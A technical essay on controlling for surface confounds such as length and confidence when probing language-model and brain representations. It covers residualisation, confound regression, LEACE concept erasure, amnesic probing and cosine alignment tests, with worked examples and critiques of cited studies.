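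The target is the model's loss at each token of a collection of Wikipedia articles. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a high loss means a bad prediction. The panel consists of the model's confidence and the norm of the representation. Carmichael fits a linear regression of loss on these two variables using the training tokens, and applies it unchanged to the rest. Carmichael then labels each token by whether its residual is positive, meaning its loss is higher than the regression predicts, and trains a linear probe to predict this label.

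The score is a partial correlation between the probe's output and the loss. Carmichael computes it on ranks, which makes it less sensitive to extreme losses and to the exact shape of the relationship. These are the results for three models:

| Variables removed | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Confidence | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Confidence and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
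| Confidence, norm and next-token entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Confidence accounts for nearly all of the drop in correlation under the standard panel, and the norm for almost none. Also removing next-token entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, lowers the correlation a good deal further. Qwen has the highest raw correlation of the three models, but once all three variables are removed, its correlation is about half of GPT-2's.

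Carmichael treats partial correlations of 0.15 or less as too weak to be a signal, because untrained probes and probes trained on shuffled labels score near or below that level. Qwen's partial correlation is above this threshold with the two-variable panel but not when next-token entropy is added. The threshold was meant for the two-variable panel, so the comparison is not strict, but it shows how much the result can depend on the choice of confounds.

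As a more demanding control, Carmichael trained a small nonlinear network to predict the loss from the full final-layer representation and added its prediction to the two-variable panel. For GPT-2, a partial correlation of 0.140 remained, so the probe at layer 8 captures information that this network did not recover from the final layer.

The surviving signal does not seem to be an artefact of the procedure. On GPT-2, probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014, compared with 0.292 for the real probe. Fitting the regression on a separate set of documents changed the partial correlation by at most 0.017 in the four models tested. A small change is expected because the regression fits only three coefficients to a very large number of tokens.

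Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and norm lowered the correlation by an average of 60.3% (range 43.8% to 75.8%). Carmichael concludes that half to three-quarters of what the probes find is "output confidence in disguise". The percentages do not quite support this, because the raw correlation is computed on all of the loss and the partial correlation only on the part that the panel doesn't explain. In the worked example, the representation with c and half of s has a raw correlation of √0.82 = 0.91 and a partial correlation of √0.5 = 0.71, a reduction of only 22%, although length alone could account for 0.64 of the squared raw correlation of 0.82. An incremental R² would have been a more direct measure.

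The controlled score also varies between models in ways size does not explain. It is 0.286 for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters but 0.091 for the version with 3 billion. Among the Pythia models, which share a training recipe, the three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads score about 0.10, and the six others score between 0.21 and 0.38. One of the low-scoring models reached 0.314 early in training and lost most of that later, while its predictions kept improving. Carmichael attributes the difference to architecture, which is plausible for Pythia, but the low scores all come from one combination of depth and head count, so the comparison cannot show which of the two matters.

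The practical gain from the surviving signal is small. Carmichael counts a token as an error if its loss is above the median, then measures the share of all errors that the probe flags and confidence misses when each flags 20% of tokens. For GPT-2 this share is 14.9%, but it would be 13.0% for a monitor that flags tokens at random. The probe's advantage over random flagging is therefore 1.9 percentage points, or 2.7 points when each monitor flags 10% of tokens.

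## Removing the confound from the representation

A researcher can subtract the confound from the representation instead of from the target. Neuroscientists usually work this way, and much of the evidence about what can go wrong comes from brain scans.

### Confound regression

Confound regression is residualisation applied to each coordinate of the representation. For coordinate j, the researcher fits a linear regression on the confound panel C,

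z_j = a_j + C·b_j + remainder

and keeps the remainder. The probe then trains on the remainders from all the coordinates.

If the confound is a category, such as the website a text came from, the best prediction for each text is its group's average, so the regression subtracts that average. Suppose a coordinate averages 3 for texts from one site and 5 for texts from another. Values of 3.5 at the first site and 5.5 at the second both become 0.5, and the probe can no longer distinguish the sites by their averages.

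After the subtraction, every coordinate and every weighted sum of coordinates has zero correlation with the confounds on the rows used for fitting. A linear regression on these rows therefore could not recover length, although the representation can still contain nonlinear information about the confounds.

### The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem connects this procedure to residualising the target. Suppose a researcher uses least squares to regress y on the representation and the confounds together, and gets the weights β for the representation. By the theorem, she would get the same β if she first residualised the representation on the confounds and then regressed y on the result. Residualising y as well does not change β.

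For the proof, let Z be the table of representations, with one row per text, and let C include a column of ones. Define

M = I − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

Multiplying a column of data by M gives its residual after a regression on C. The full regression is

y = Cα + Zβ + e

where least squares guarantees that the error e is orthogonal to every column of C and Z. Now multiply by M, as *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026) does in its version of the proof. The term MC is zero, because C predicts itself perfectly, and Me equals e, because C predicts none of e. This leaves

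My = MZβ + e

The columns of MZ are combinations of columns of Z and C, so e is orthogonal to them too. This orthogonality defines a least-squares fit, so β also solves the regression of My on MZ. Regressing the raw target y on MZ gives the same weights, because y differs from My only by a combination of columns of C, which are all orthogonal to MZ. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) points out that this result is linear algebra and needs no assumptions about how the data arose.

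The single number z = c + s from the worked example makes a quick check. The target is y = 0.8c + 0.6s, which equals 0.2c + 0.6z, so the full regression gives z a weight of 0.6. These are the results of the four possible regressions on z alone:

| What the researcher residualises | Regression | Weight | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | y on c + s | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Target only | 0.6s on c + s | 0.3 | 0.50 |
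| Representation only | y on s | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.6s on s | 0.6 | 1.00 |

Only the two procedures that residualise the representation recover the weight of 0.6. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) accordingly calls residualising the predictor crucial and residualising the outcome optional.

The theorem applies to weights, but researchers judge probes by their scores, which still differ. Residualising only the representation gives the incremental R², while residualising both the representation and the target gives the squared partial correlation. Both procedures use the known lengths to edit the representation, so the scores can include information that a probe could not read from the representation alone.

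Snoek and colleagues note that the equality of weights also fails for ridge regression and other methods that penalise large weights. Most probes use such methods, so the theorem describes the procedures only approximately.

Whether to residualise the target as well as the representation often depends on the type of target. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI*, which predicts personal traits from brain activity, residualises both the brain data and the target when predicting age, neuroticism and fluid intelligence, but only the brain data when predicting sex. Residualising a binary label turns it into a continuous value, which an ordinary classifier cannot use as a label.

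### Decoding gender from brain scans

Snoek and colleagues ran the best-known test of confound regression, and their results depended heavily on which rows they used to fit the regression. They trained a linear classifier to decode gender from the brain scans of 122 women and 95 men, with brain size as the confound. One set of scans measured grey matter at 412,473 points, and the other measured white matter at 128,340 points. They scored the classifier by ten-fold cross-validation, which holds out each tenth of the people in turn while the classifier trains on the rest. The score was F1, a measure of classification quality for which chance was 0.5.

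Brain size was clearly a confound. It correlated with gender at 0.59 when measured from grey matter and at 0.65 when measured from white matter. A classifier given only brain size reached an F1 of 0.81 with the grey-matter measure and 0.78 with the white-matter measure.

One study fitted the confound regression to all 217 people before running the cross-validation, as several earlier studies had done. Performance fell significantly below chance in every white-matter analysis and in some of the grey-matter ones. A classifier that has lost its signal should score at chance, so one that reliably scores below chance must have learned something systematically wrong for the held-out people.

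A small invented example shows how this happens. The dataset has ten women and ten men, one feature, and a confound that coincides with gender. Regressing out the confound on the whole dataset makes the feature average exactly zero for each gender. One woman and one man are then held out for testing. If the held-out woman's value is 0.9, the other nine women must average −0.1, and if the held-out man's value is −0.9, the other nine men must average 0.1. A classifier trained on the remaining eighteen people learns that women have lower values than men, so it gets both held-out people wrong. If the signs are reversed, it learns the opposite rule and again gets both wrong.

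Real confounds only partly coincide with the target, so the effect is weaker, but it accumulates over features. When Snoek and colleagues simulated data with no real signal, accuracy fell as they added features or strengthened the correlation between confound and target. With 1,000 features and a perfect correlation, accuracy was 0%. They traced this to the regression, which leaves the correlations between features and target closer to zero than they would be by chance. A feature with a positive correlation in the training rows then tends to have a negative one in the held-out rows. Across 500 random datasets, a measure of this change correlated with accuracy at −0.93.

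The remedy is to fit the regression inside each fold, estimating a_j and b_j from the training rows and using those values to correct both the training and held-out rows. The held-out people then have no influence on the fit, so their values no longer have to offset everyone else's. In the simulations without signal, this brought accuracy back to chance at every strength of correlation. On the real scans, performance was lower than without correction but significantly above chance in every analysis, which suggests that the scans contain information about gender beyond what brain size linearly explains.

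Snoek and colleagues suspect that the bias has produced false negatives in the literature. Todd and colleagues (2013) could no longer decode which rule people were following from their brain activity after regressing reaction time out of the whole dataset. Woolgar and colleagues (2014) controlled for reaction time in a different way and found widespread decoding. Snoek and colleagues expect the same bias when researchers residualise a graded target on the whole dataset, which is another reason to fit the predictor g on the training rows alone.

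More, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, repeated the comparison on recordings of resting brain activity, controlling for brain size and age. They cross-validated on 377 people and then tested the trained classifiers on 54 others. The scores below are balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies for women and men) for one of their two types of data, correlations in activity between brain regions:

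| Test | No correction | Whole-dataset regression | Fold-wise regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, 377 people | 0.785 | 0.455 | 0.575 |
| 54 new people | 0.761 | 0.654 | 0.654 |

The two corrections give the same result on new people, 0.654, because after cross-validation both fit one regression to all 377 people. The fold-wise estimate of 0.575 was too low, but closer than the whole-dataset estimate. With only 54 new people, the 0.654 is uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way, so the comparison supports fold-wise fitting but doesn't establish how accurate it is.

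Researchers have since applied the fold-wise procedure to surface properties. *Family lexicon*, a study relating language models to brain activity, applies it to the length of the names participants were thinking about.

### Matching by discarding samples

Another way to break the link between confound and target is to discard samples until the two no longer correlate. Snoek and colleagues also tested this, removing people until the correlation between brain size and gender was no longer significant (p above 0.1). This left 117 people for grey matter and 131 for white matter.

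Many of the scores rose after matching, especially for grey matter. They had expected lower scores, because the classifier had lost a strong cue and almost half of its data. To find out why, they simulated 1,000 datasets with a single feature and examined the one in which matching helped most, raising performance from 0.589 to 0.801. The classifier misclassified 75% of the discarded samples but only 20% of the retained ones, so matching had mostly removed the hard cases. The retained people were also easier to classify in the real scans.

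Discarding examples to balance a confound can make the target classes easier to separate when a feature responds to the target and the confound in opposite directions. Suppose one coordinate rises with complexity and falls with length. To balance the lengths, a researcher discards the longest complex sentences and the shortest simple ones. The longest complex sentences have the lowest values among complex sentences, and the shortest simple ones have the highest values among simple sentences. The two classes overlap in these sentences, so removing them leaves a clearer separation between the classes.

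Snoek and colleagues call the increase a bias and advise against matching by discarding data. Their evidence shows that a score from a matched sample may not hold for the full population. It is weaker evidence that the score is wrong for the matched sample, because in this example the length effect was hiding a signal about complexity, and matching exposed it.

Other studies disagree about how well matching works. *Classifying sex with volume-matched brain MRI* supports it, reporting that classifiers still reach at least 92% accuracy when the women and men have the same head volume. Studies that corrected for volume by calculation had reported about 60% to 66%. Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022), in *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, got the opposite result from Snoek and colleagues. When they discarded samples, they lost roughly 100 to 250 training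 cases and their main result was no longer significant. They instead repeated cases from the smaller groups in the training data.

### Erasing a concept without knowing its value

Confound regression requires the confound's value for every new input, because that value determines how much to subtract. Length is easy to count, but human annotations are harder to get, and supplying the value is awkward when editing a representation inside a running network. Concept erasure avoids this requirement by fitting a fixed transformation that takes only the representation as input.

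The standard method is least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in 2023. It applies a transformation r(z) = Pz + b to the representation z so that every coordinate of r(z) has zero covariance with the concept. Of all the transformations of this form that achieve this, LEACE uses the one that minimizes the average squared distance between r(z) and z.

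For a concept with categories, the covariance is zero exactly when every category has the same average representation. Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear classifier then cannot achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores its input, for any convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises. With a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss within a category is at least its loss at the category's average. If all the averages coincide, giving every input the classifier's output at that shared average therefore does at least as well. For a graded confound such as length, the guarantee covers only least-squares regression.

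The solution has a closed form. Let μ be the mean of z, and let W be the matrix that whitens the data, which means rescaling it so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Then

r(z) = z − W⁻¹ΠW(z − μ)

where Π is the projection onto the whitened covariances between z and the concept. The method whitens the representation, finds the part in the directions that covary with the concept, reverses the whitening, and subtracts the result. A numerical or yes-or-no confound costs at most one dimension, so erasing length, one token count and token entropy removes at most three dimensions from a representation that may have thousands. A confound with k categories can cost up to k − 1. When Belrose and colleagues erased the grammatical category of words, which had 18 possible values, the representation lost 17 dimensions.

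Suppose z = (c + a, a), where c is length and a is independent of it. Only the first coordinate covaries with length, so r(z) cannot depend on that coordinate. LEACE uses the second coordinate to restore the a in the first, and returns (a, a). The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for setting the first coordinate to zero, which gives (0, a).

Confound regression also returns (a, a) here. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a post from the research group behind the method, shows how the two are related. If the concept's value is known for every row, the smallest edit that removes all covariance is the least-squares residual, with the mean added back, which is confound regression. LEACE is the best available edit when that value is missing, and the lack of it can be costly:

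| Representation | Confound regression, using z and c | LEACE, using z alone |
|---|---|---|
| (c, a) | (0, a) | (0, a) |
| (c + a, a) | (a, a) | (a, a) |
| The single number c + s | s | 0 |

In the last row, the representation has only one coordinate, so LEACE must erase everything. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives a case with several coordinates in which exact LEACE also returns zero, even though some of the covariances it removed were small. This can happen when the concept has as many dimensions as the representation.

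Confound regression uses the confound's value to edit the representation, so it can add information about the confound to the representation, a failure known as confound-leakage. LEACE cannot do this, because its output depends only on the representation z.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee about linear classifiers is limited. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the group means are equal, because AUROC depends only on how the score ranks the examples. For example, after erasure one group might always score 0 while the other scores −1 with probability 90% and 9 with probability 10%. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression on this score does no better than a constant prediction. But a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second 90% of the time, and a threshold set by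 hand at −0.5 would classify 95% of a balanced sample correctly.

After linear erasure, nonlinear probes can recover more of a concept than linear probes can. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example in which a curved boundary still separates two small groups of points after LEACE. Stronger erasers usually remove more of the other information in the representation. With the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a concept becomes steadily harder to recover as fewer dimensions are preserved.

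LEACE also doesn't guarantee that other concepts stay intact. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports that if the directions of two features have cosine similarity ρ, projecting one out leaves the other with only 1 − ρ² of its squared length. At ρ = 0.8, that is 36%. A different linear map can delete the first direction and preserve the second exactly, but it has to amplify some other direction, by a factor of 1.67 when ρ = 0.8.

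SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE, makes this kind of trade-off. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) explains that SPLINCE also requires the covariance between the representation and the task label to stay the same. For z = (c, a) in the worked example, where a carries half the variance of s, LEACE returns (0, a) and SPLINCE returns about (1.9a, a). SPLINCE keeps the covariance with complexity by scaling up the remaining signal. Both results contain only a, so a least-squares probe refitted to either reaches the same R² of 0.18. SPLINCE may help a classifier that is already fixed or that penalises large weights, but in this case it preserves no more evidence about complexity than LEACE does.

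An eraser is also valid only for the network it was fitted on. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) refits LEACE every five epochs, because further training can move the information into directions that the old eraser does not remove. Probing studies avoid this problem by leaving the network unchanged.

### Erasing a property and observing the output

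All the procedures so far test whether information is present in a representation. Erasure can also test whether the network uses that information. The researcher erases a property at some layer, lets the network continue from the edited representation, and checks whether its output changes. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 and called it amnesic probing.

A drop in performance is not enough, since almost any damage to a representation causes one. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, lay out the full procedure:

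1. Check that a probe can predict the property before erasure and fails afterwards.
2. Measure how much worse the network performs its main task.
3. Remove the same number of random directions and check that this does less harm.
4. Give the network the correct labels for the erased property and check that performance recovers.

They applied it to BERT, a language model from 2018, and compared LEACE with an older method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier for the property, removes the directions it uses, and repeats until new classifiers fail. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any erasure:

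| Property erased | LEACE | As many random directions | INLP | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 labels) | 86.8% | 93.7% | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Fine word category (45 labels) | 71.0% | 94.0% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Coarse word category (12 labels) | 90.2% | 94.0% | 73.0% | 90.2% |

The large drop after INLP removed grammatical relations is weak evidence that BERT depends on them, because INLP used 779 projections, more than the 768 coordinates of BERT's representation, and the same number of random projections did even more harm. With LEACE, erasing the property always did more harm than the random control, so the drops are better evidence that BERT uses grammatical information. The two methods differed less in the test with restored labels, where accuracy for fine word categories recovered to 96.8% after LEACE and 92.2% after INLP.

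The layer where a probe best detects a concept can differ from the layer where the model most relies on it. When Belrose and colleagues erased word categories from one BERT layer at a time, the damage was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. Linear probes for word category do best at earlier layers, so a researcher who chose the layer with the highest probe score would have missed layer 11.

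Belrose and colleagues then erased word categories from every layer of larger language models. Each edit changes what later layers receive, so they fitted the erasers in order, starting from the first layer. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older eraser that does not minimise the change to the representation raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. The size of the measured effect therefore depends heavily on what else the eraser removes.

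However, random directions do not control for a confound. In the worked example with z = (c, a), erasing complexity removes the direction that covaries with it, and 78% of that direction's squared norm lies along c, the length coordinate. A linear probe could predict length perfectly before the erasure but would reach an R² of only 0.22 after it, so a change in the network's output could come from the loss of length. Erasing the residualised target instead removes a and leaves length intact. A change in output would then be evidence that the network uses the part of complexity that length does not predict.

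## Comparing the concept direction with confound directions

In the worked example, the raw probe for complexity puts a weight of 0.8 on length, but this weight is not visible in its score. In the alignment test, a researcher trains a second probe to predict length and compares the two probes' weight vectors to see how far their directions overlap.

### The test and its null distribution

Elabid and colleagues use a version with these steps:

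1. Train a linear probe for the target and call its weight vector w.
2. Train the same kind of probe for each confound in the panel. Their weight vectors, u₁ to u_M, are the confound directions.
3. Compute the cosine between w and each confound direction, w·u / (‖w‖ × ‖u‖).
4. Keep the largest absolute value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with many random directions in place of w, and check how often they score as high.

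Step 5 supplies the null distribution, the range of values that chance would produce. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. Its distribution is close to normal, so its absolute value averages about 0.8/√d. In 256 dimensions that is 0.05. Keeping the largest of several values raises the level of chance:

| Dimensions | Average absolute cosine with one direction | Average of the largest of four | Largest of four, exceeded by 5% of random directions |
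|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.050 | 0.091 | 0.156 |
| 1,024 | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.078 |
| 4,096 | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.039 |

The columns for four confounds assume that the confound directions are at right angles to each other. Elabid and colleagues also studied four confounds, in a 256-dimensional molecular model. The median alignment was far above chance for the raw targets and lower, but still above chance, for the residualised targets.

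Random directions are spread evenly over all dimensions, which makes this null too easy to exceed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used representations with 8,192 dimensions, but the variance was so concentrated that the effective number was below 100. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights relies mostly on the high-variance dimensions. Two unrelated directions confined to 100 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.08, compared with 0.009 for directions spread over all 8,192. A stricter null uses the weight vectors of probes trained on shuffled targets, which at least reproduce the biases of the fitting procedure.

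### How residualisation changes the direction

The alignment test and residualisation are more closely related than they look. Let Z be the table of representations in the training rows, with the mean of each column subtracted. The least-squares weights for a target y are

w = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀy

The matrix in front of y does not depend on y, so the weights for a sum of targets are the sum of the weights for each target. Suppose the confound regression is linear, g(C) = γ₀ + γ₁c₁ + … + γ_M c_M. The residualised target is y minus this sum, so a probe trained on the same rows has the weights

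w_res = w_raw − (γ₁u₁ + … + γ_M u_M)

The constant γ₀ changes only the probe's constant b, so a researcher who has the raw direction, the confound directions and the coefficients of g can compute the residual direction without training another probe. A fall in alignment after residualisation is therefore not independent evidence that the subtraction worked.

The identity also holds for ridge regression if every probe uses the same penalty. It is only approximate for the ridge directions in the molecular study, where the penalty was 0.01 for the properties and 1 for the confounds. It fails for logistic regression, whose weights are not linear in the labels.

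In the worked example with z = (c, a), the raw direction w_raw is (0.80, 0.42), the length direction u is (1, 0) and γ is 0.8. The residual direction is (0, 0.42), and the cosine with length falls from 0.88 to 0. It reaches zero because the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In general, the regression sets γ so that the residualised target is uncorrelated with length in the data, but the residual direction is orthogonal to u only when γ = w_raw·u / ‖u‖².

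The two values of γ differ when coordinates correlate. Suppose z has two coordinates, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. Let length be the first coordinate, so that u = (1, 0). These are the results for two targets that the probe can predict perfectly:

| Target | Raw direction | Cosine with u | Residual direction | Cosine with u | Correlation of predictions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
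| z₂ | (0, 1) | 0 | (−0.8, 1) | −0.62 | 0.80, then 0 |
| z₁ + z₂ | (1, 1) | 0.71 | (−0.8, 1) | −0.62 | 0.95, then 0 |

The last column gives the correlation between the outputs of the target probe and the length probe. For z₁ + z₂, the absolute cosine falls from 0.71 to 0.62, which is the usual pattern. A target that correlates with length typically has a raw direction containing some of u, and residualisation either removes only part of that component or overshoots and reverses its sign. For z₂, residualisation raises the absolute cosine from 0 to 0.62, even though it removes the entire correlation with length. An above-chance alignment after residualisation is therefore not evidence that it failed.

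### Cosine and the correlation of predictions

The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in this example are at right angles, but their probes' predictions correlate at 0.8. The cosine compares weights and doesn't account for how the representations vary, so it also depends on the units of the coordinates.

If a researcher rotates all the representations, the weight vectors rotate with them and the cosine stays the same, but rescaling individual coordinates can change it. For example, two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If the researcher divides the first coordinate by 10, both probes need ten times the weight on it to make the same predictions. Their weights become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the cosine rises to 0.98, although neither probe's output has changed for any text. Many researchers standardise each coordinate before fitting, so they need to state which version of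 the weights they compare.

The correlation of the two probes' predictions does not have this problem. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the representations, it is

corr(w·z, u·z) = wᵀΣu / √(wᵀΣw × uᵀΣu)

The correlation between the two probes' outputs equals the cosine between their weight vectors if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Rescaling the coordinates doesn't affect the correlation, because the changes to the weights and the covariance matrix Σ cancel out. To compute it, a researcher only has to run both probes on the same texts and correlate the outputs.

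In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) give evidence that the correlation between two probes' predictions is more informative than the plain cosine between their directions. They trained probes on one dataset, tested them on another, and compared each with a reference probe trained on the second dataset. Across eight combinations of model, layer and subject matter, the correlation of predictions accounted for at least 93% of the variance in the transferred probe's AUROC, while the plain cosine accounted for 6% to 72%.

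Their explanation uses the distance s between the average outputs for the two classes, in units of the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are equally common, the outputs are normally distributed and the reference probe separates the classes very well, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and correlation ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both quantities rise with s and level off in similar ways, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The relationship was weaker when the reference direction was simply the difference between class averages (79% of the variance), and in simulations with very unequal classes (84%).

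Ying and colleagues compared probes for concepts such as truthfulness, but the algebra also applies to probes for surface confounds because it does not depend on what the labels mean. If a complexity probe's predictions correlate at 0.5 with those of a good probe for long versus short texts, then s is 1.15, so the complexity probe would distinguish long texts from short ones with an AUROC of about 0.79.

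### Weights that cancel something out

A coordinate can have a large weight without carrying information about the target. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) made this point about brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A classifier may give weight to a channel that contains only noise, because subtracting that channel removes the same noise from another channel.

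*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* illustrates this with two brain connections, one equal to the target minus noise and the other equal to the noise. The best predictor adds them with equal weights, even though the second is unrelated to the target.

The same thing can happen with length. Suppose z = (s + c, c), where c is length and s is the part of complexity unrelated to length. A probe for s has the weights (1, −1), and the length probe has the weights (0, 1). Their cosine is −0.71 because the probe for s subtracts length. That magnitude is far above chance in any large representation, but the first probe's output is s, which is uncorrelated with length.

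Haufe and colleagues recommend converting weights into an activation pattern, which lists how strongly each coordinate covaries with the probe's output. The pattern is proportional to Σw. Here it is (1, 0), which correctly shows that the second coordinate is unrelated to s. But comparing patterns does not solve the alignment problem. Length affects both coordinates, so its pattern is (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 0). Multiplying one probe's weights by the other's pattern gives the covariance of their predictions, wᵀΣu, which here is 1 − 1 = 0.

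Conversely, a coordinate related to the target can get no weight. Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup (2017), in *The right tool for the right question*, modeled four brain variables that all respond to a stimulus, with effects of 1, −2, 1 and 2. The best linear decoder gives them weights of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, because the first variable already contains everything the others could add. Without the first variable, the remaining weights are −1/7, −1/7 and 1/7, so the third variable gets a negative weight even though it rises with the stimulus.

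A probe's weights and its pattern differ widely in real language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes across 25 tasks and two models. The median cosine between weights and pattern was 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other. The pattern pointed in almost the same direction as the difference between the two class averages, with a median cosine of 0.99.

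The choice of fitting method therefore has a large effect on an alignment test. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses three methods to predict which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B will follow: the difference between class averages, the same difference corrected for the covariance within classes, and logistic regression. At their best layers, the methods reached balanced accuracies of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.92. Yet the average absolute cosine was only 0.02 between the first and second directions, 0.07 between the first and third, and 0.30 between the second and third. In the model's 4,096 dimensions, 0.02 is close to chance. If two successful probes for the same concept can be nearly at right angles, a low cosine between a concept probe and a length probe is weak evidence that they detect different things.

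### Shortcuts during fine-tuning

*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) uses the cosine to monitor whether a model is learning a shortcut. Singh fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on three tasks in which a surface property predicted most of the answers. In the first, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the second, a prefix naming "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" matched the sentiment. The third task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the shortcut was the share of words the two had in common.

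At every tenth of the training, Singh fitted one probe for the correct label and one for the shortcut at each layer, and took the absolute cosine between them. The damage from a shortcut is the gap between accuracy on a test set where the shortcut works and accuracy on one where it doesn't. The table gives results for training sets in which 99% of examples fit the shortcut. The cosines are approximate ranges over the course of training, and the last column comes from separate runs that added a penalty meant to keep the label and the shortcut apart:

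| Shortcut | Accuracy gap in points (Llama, Gemma) | Cosine in deeper layers (Llama, Gemma) | Gain in accuracy without the shortcut, in points (Llama, Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 51, 39 | 0.25–0.28, 0.31–0.34 | 10.0, 10.0 |
| Speaker prefix | 30, 15 | 0.09–0.15, 0.08–0.14 | −0.2, −0.2 |
| Shared words | 15, 14 | 0.10–0.15, 0.06–0.11 | 10.0, 10.0 |

The capitals shortcut produced the highest cosines and the largest drop in accuracy. Llama scored 49.0% on ordinary reviews after training with this shortcut, compared with 93.2% after training without it. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with the task direction, and that even an easily decoded shortcut can be mostly harmless if the two directions don't align.

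The other two shortcuts do not fit this conclusion well. In Llama, the speaker prefix did twice as much damage as shared words, at about the same cosine. The prefix also did harm when its cosine was low. In the runs that tested the penalty, its final cosine was below 0.01 without any penalty, yet Llama still had a gap of 14.0 points, compared with 15.0 for shared words.

Singh also reports no null distribution. The probes for reviews used only 100 examples. If they penalised large weights, as is standard, their directions would lie in the space spanned by those examples, which has at most 100 dimensions. The value expected by chance would then be at least 0.08, which is close to the lower values for the prefix.

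The penalty acts on the correlation between the two probes' outputs, not on the cosine. For capitals, it reduced the final cosine from 0.28 to 0.07 in Llama and from 0.23 to 0.05 in Gemma. This is some evidence that separating the two signals helps, but accuracy rose by exactly 10.0 points in all four successful cases. Identical gains across two models and two tasks would be a strange coincidence, so the result needs replication.

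### When projection reverses the sign

Some researchers try to disentangle directions by removing what they share. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, did this for three components of supportive replies: emotional reactions such as warmth, interpretations of what the other person is going through, and explorations, which are mostly questions. For each component, they subtracted the average representation of 100 replies that lacked it from the average of 100 that had it. They then projected out of each direction everything that lay in the plane of the other two. These are the cosines at layer 15, before and after:

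| Pair | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions and explorations | 0.08, 0.06 | 0.13, 0.03 | 0.09, 0.05 |
| Reactions and interpretations | −0.29, 0.29 | −0.32, 0.30 | −0.25, 0.24 |
| Explorations and interpretations | −0.45, 0.45 | −0.46, 0.45 | −0.53, 0.53 |

Two of the three cosines changed sign in every model and kept almost the same size. Ha and colleagues attribute this to a substantial component that all three directions share, but the reversal follows from the procedure. If two unit vectors v₁ and v₂ have cosine ρ, removing from each its projection on the other gives v₁ − ρv₂ and v₂ − ρv₁. Their inner product is −ρ(1 − ρ²) and each has length √(1 − ρ²), so their cosine is −ρ, and an angle of 60° becomes 120°.

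With three vectors, the new cosine between a and b is minus their partial cosine given the third vector, c:

new cosine = −(ρ_ab − ρ_ac ρ_bc) / √((1 − ρ_ac²)(1 − ρ_bc²))

For reactions and interpretations in Llama, the formula gives (0.29 − 0.036)/0.89 = 0.29, which matches the measured value. It also reproduces Llama's other two values. The cosines after projection therefore add no information to the three original cosines, and they cannot show whether the components are separate in the model.

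Steering Llama with the projected directions, rescaled to their original lengths, had 84% of the original effect on explorations and 50% of the original effect on interpretations. The effect on emotional reactions did not shrink. The removed parts evidently contributed to the behaviour, at least for interpretations.

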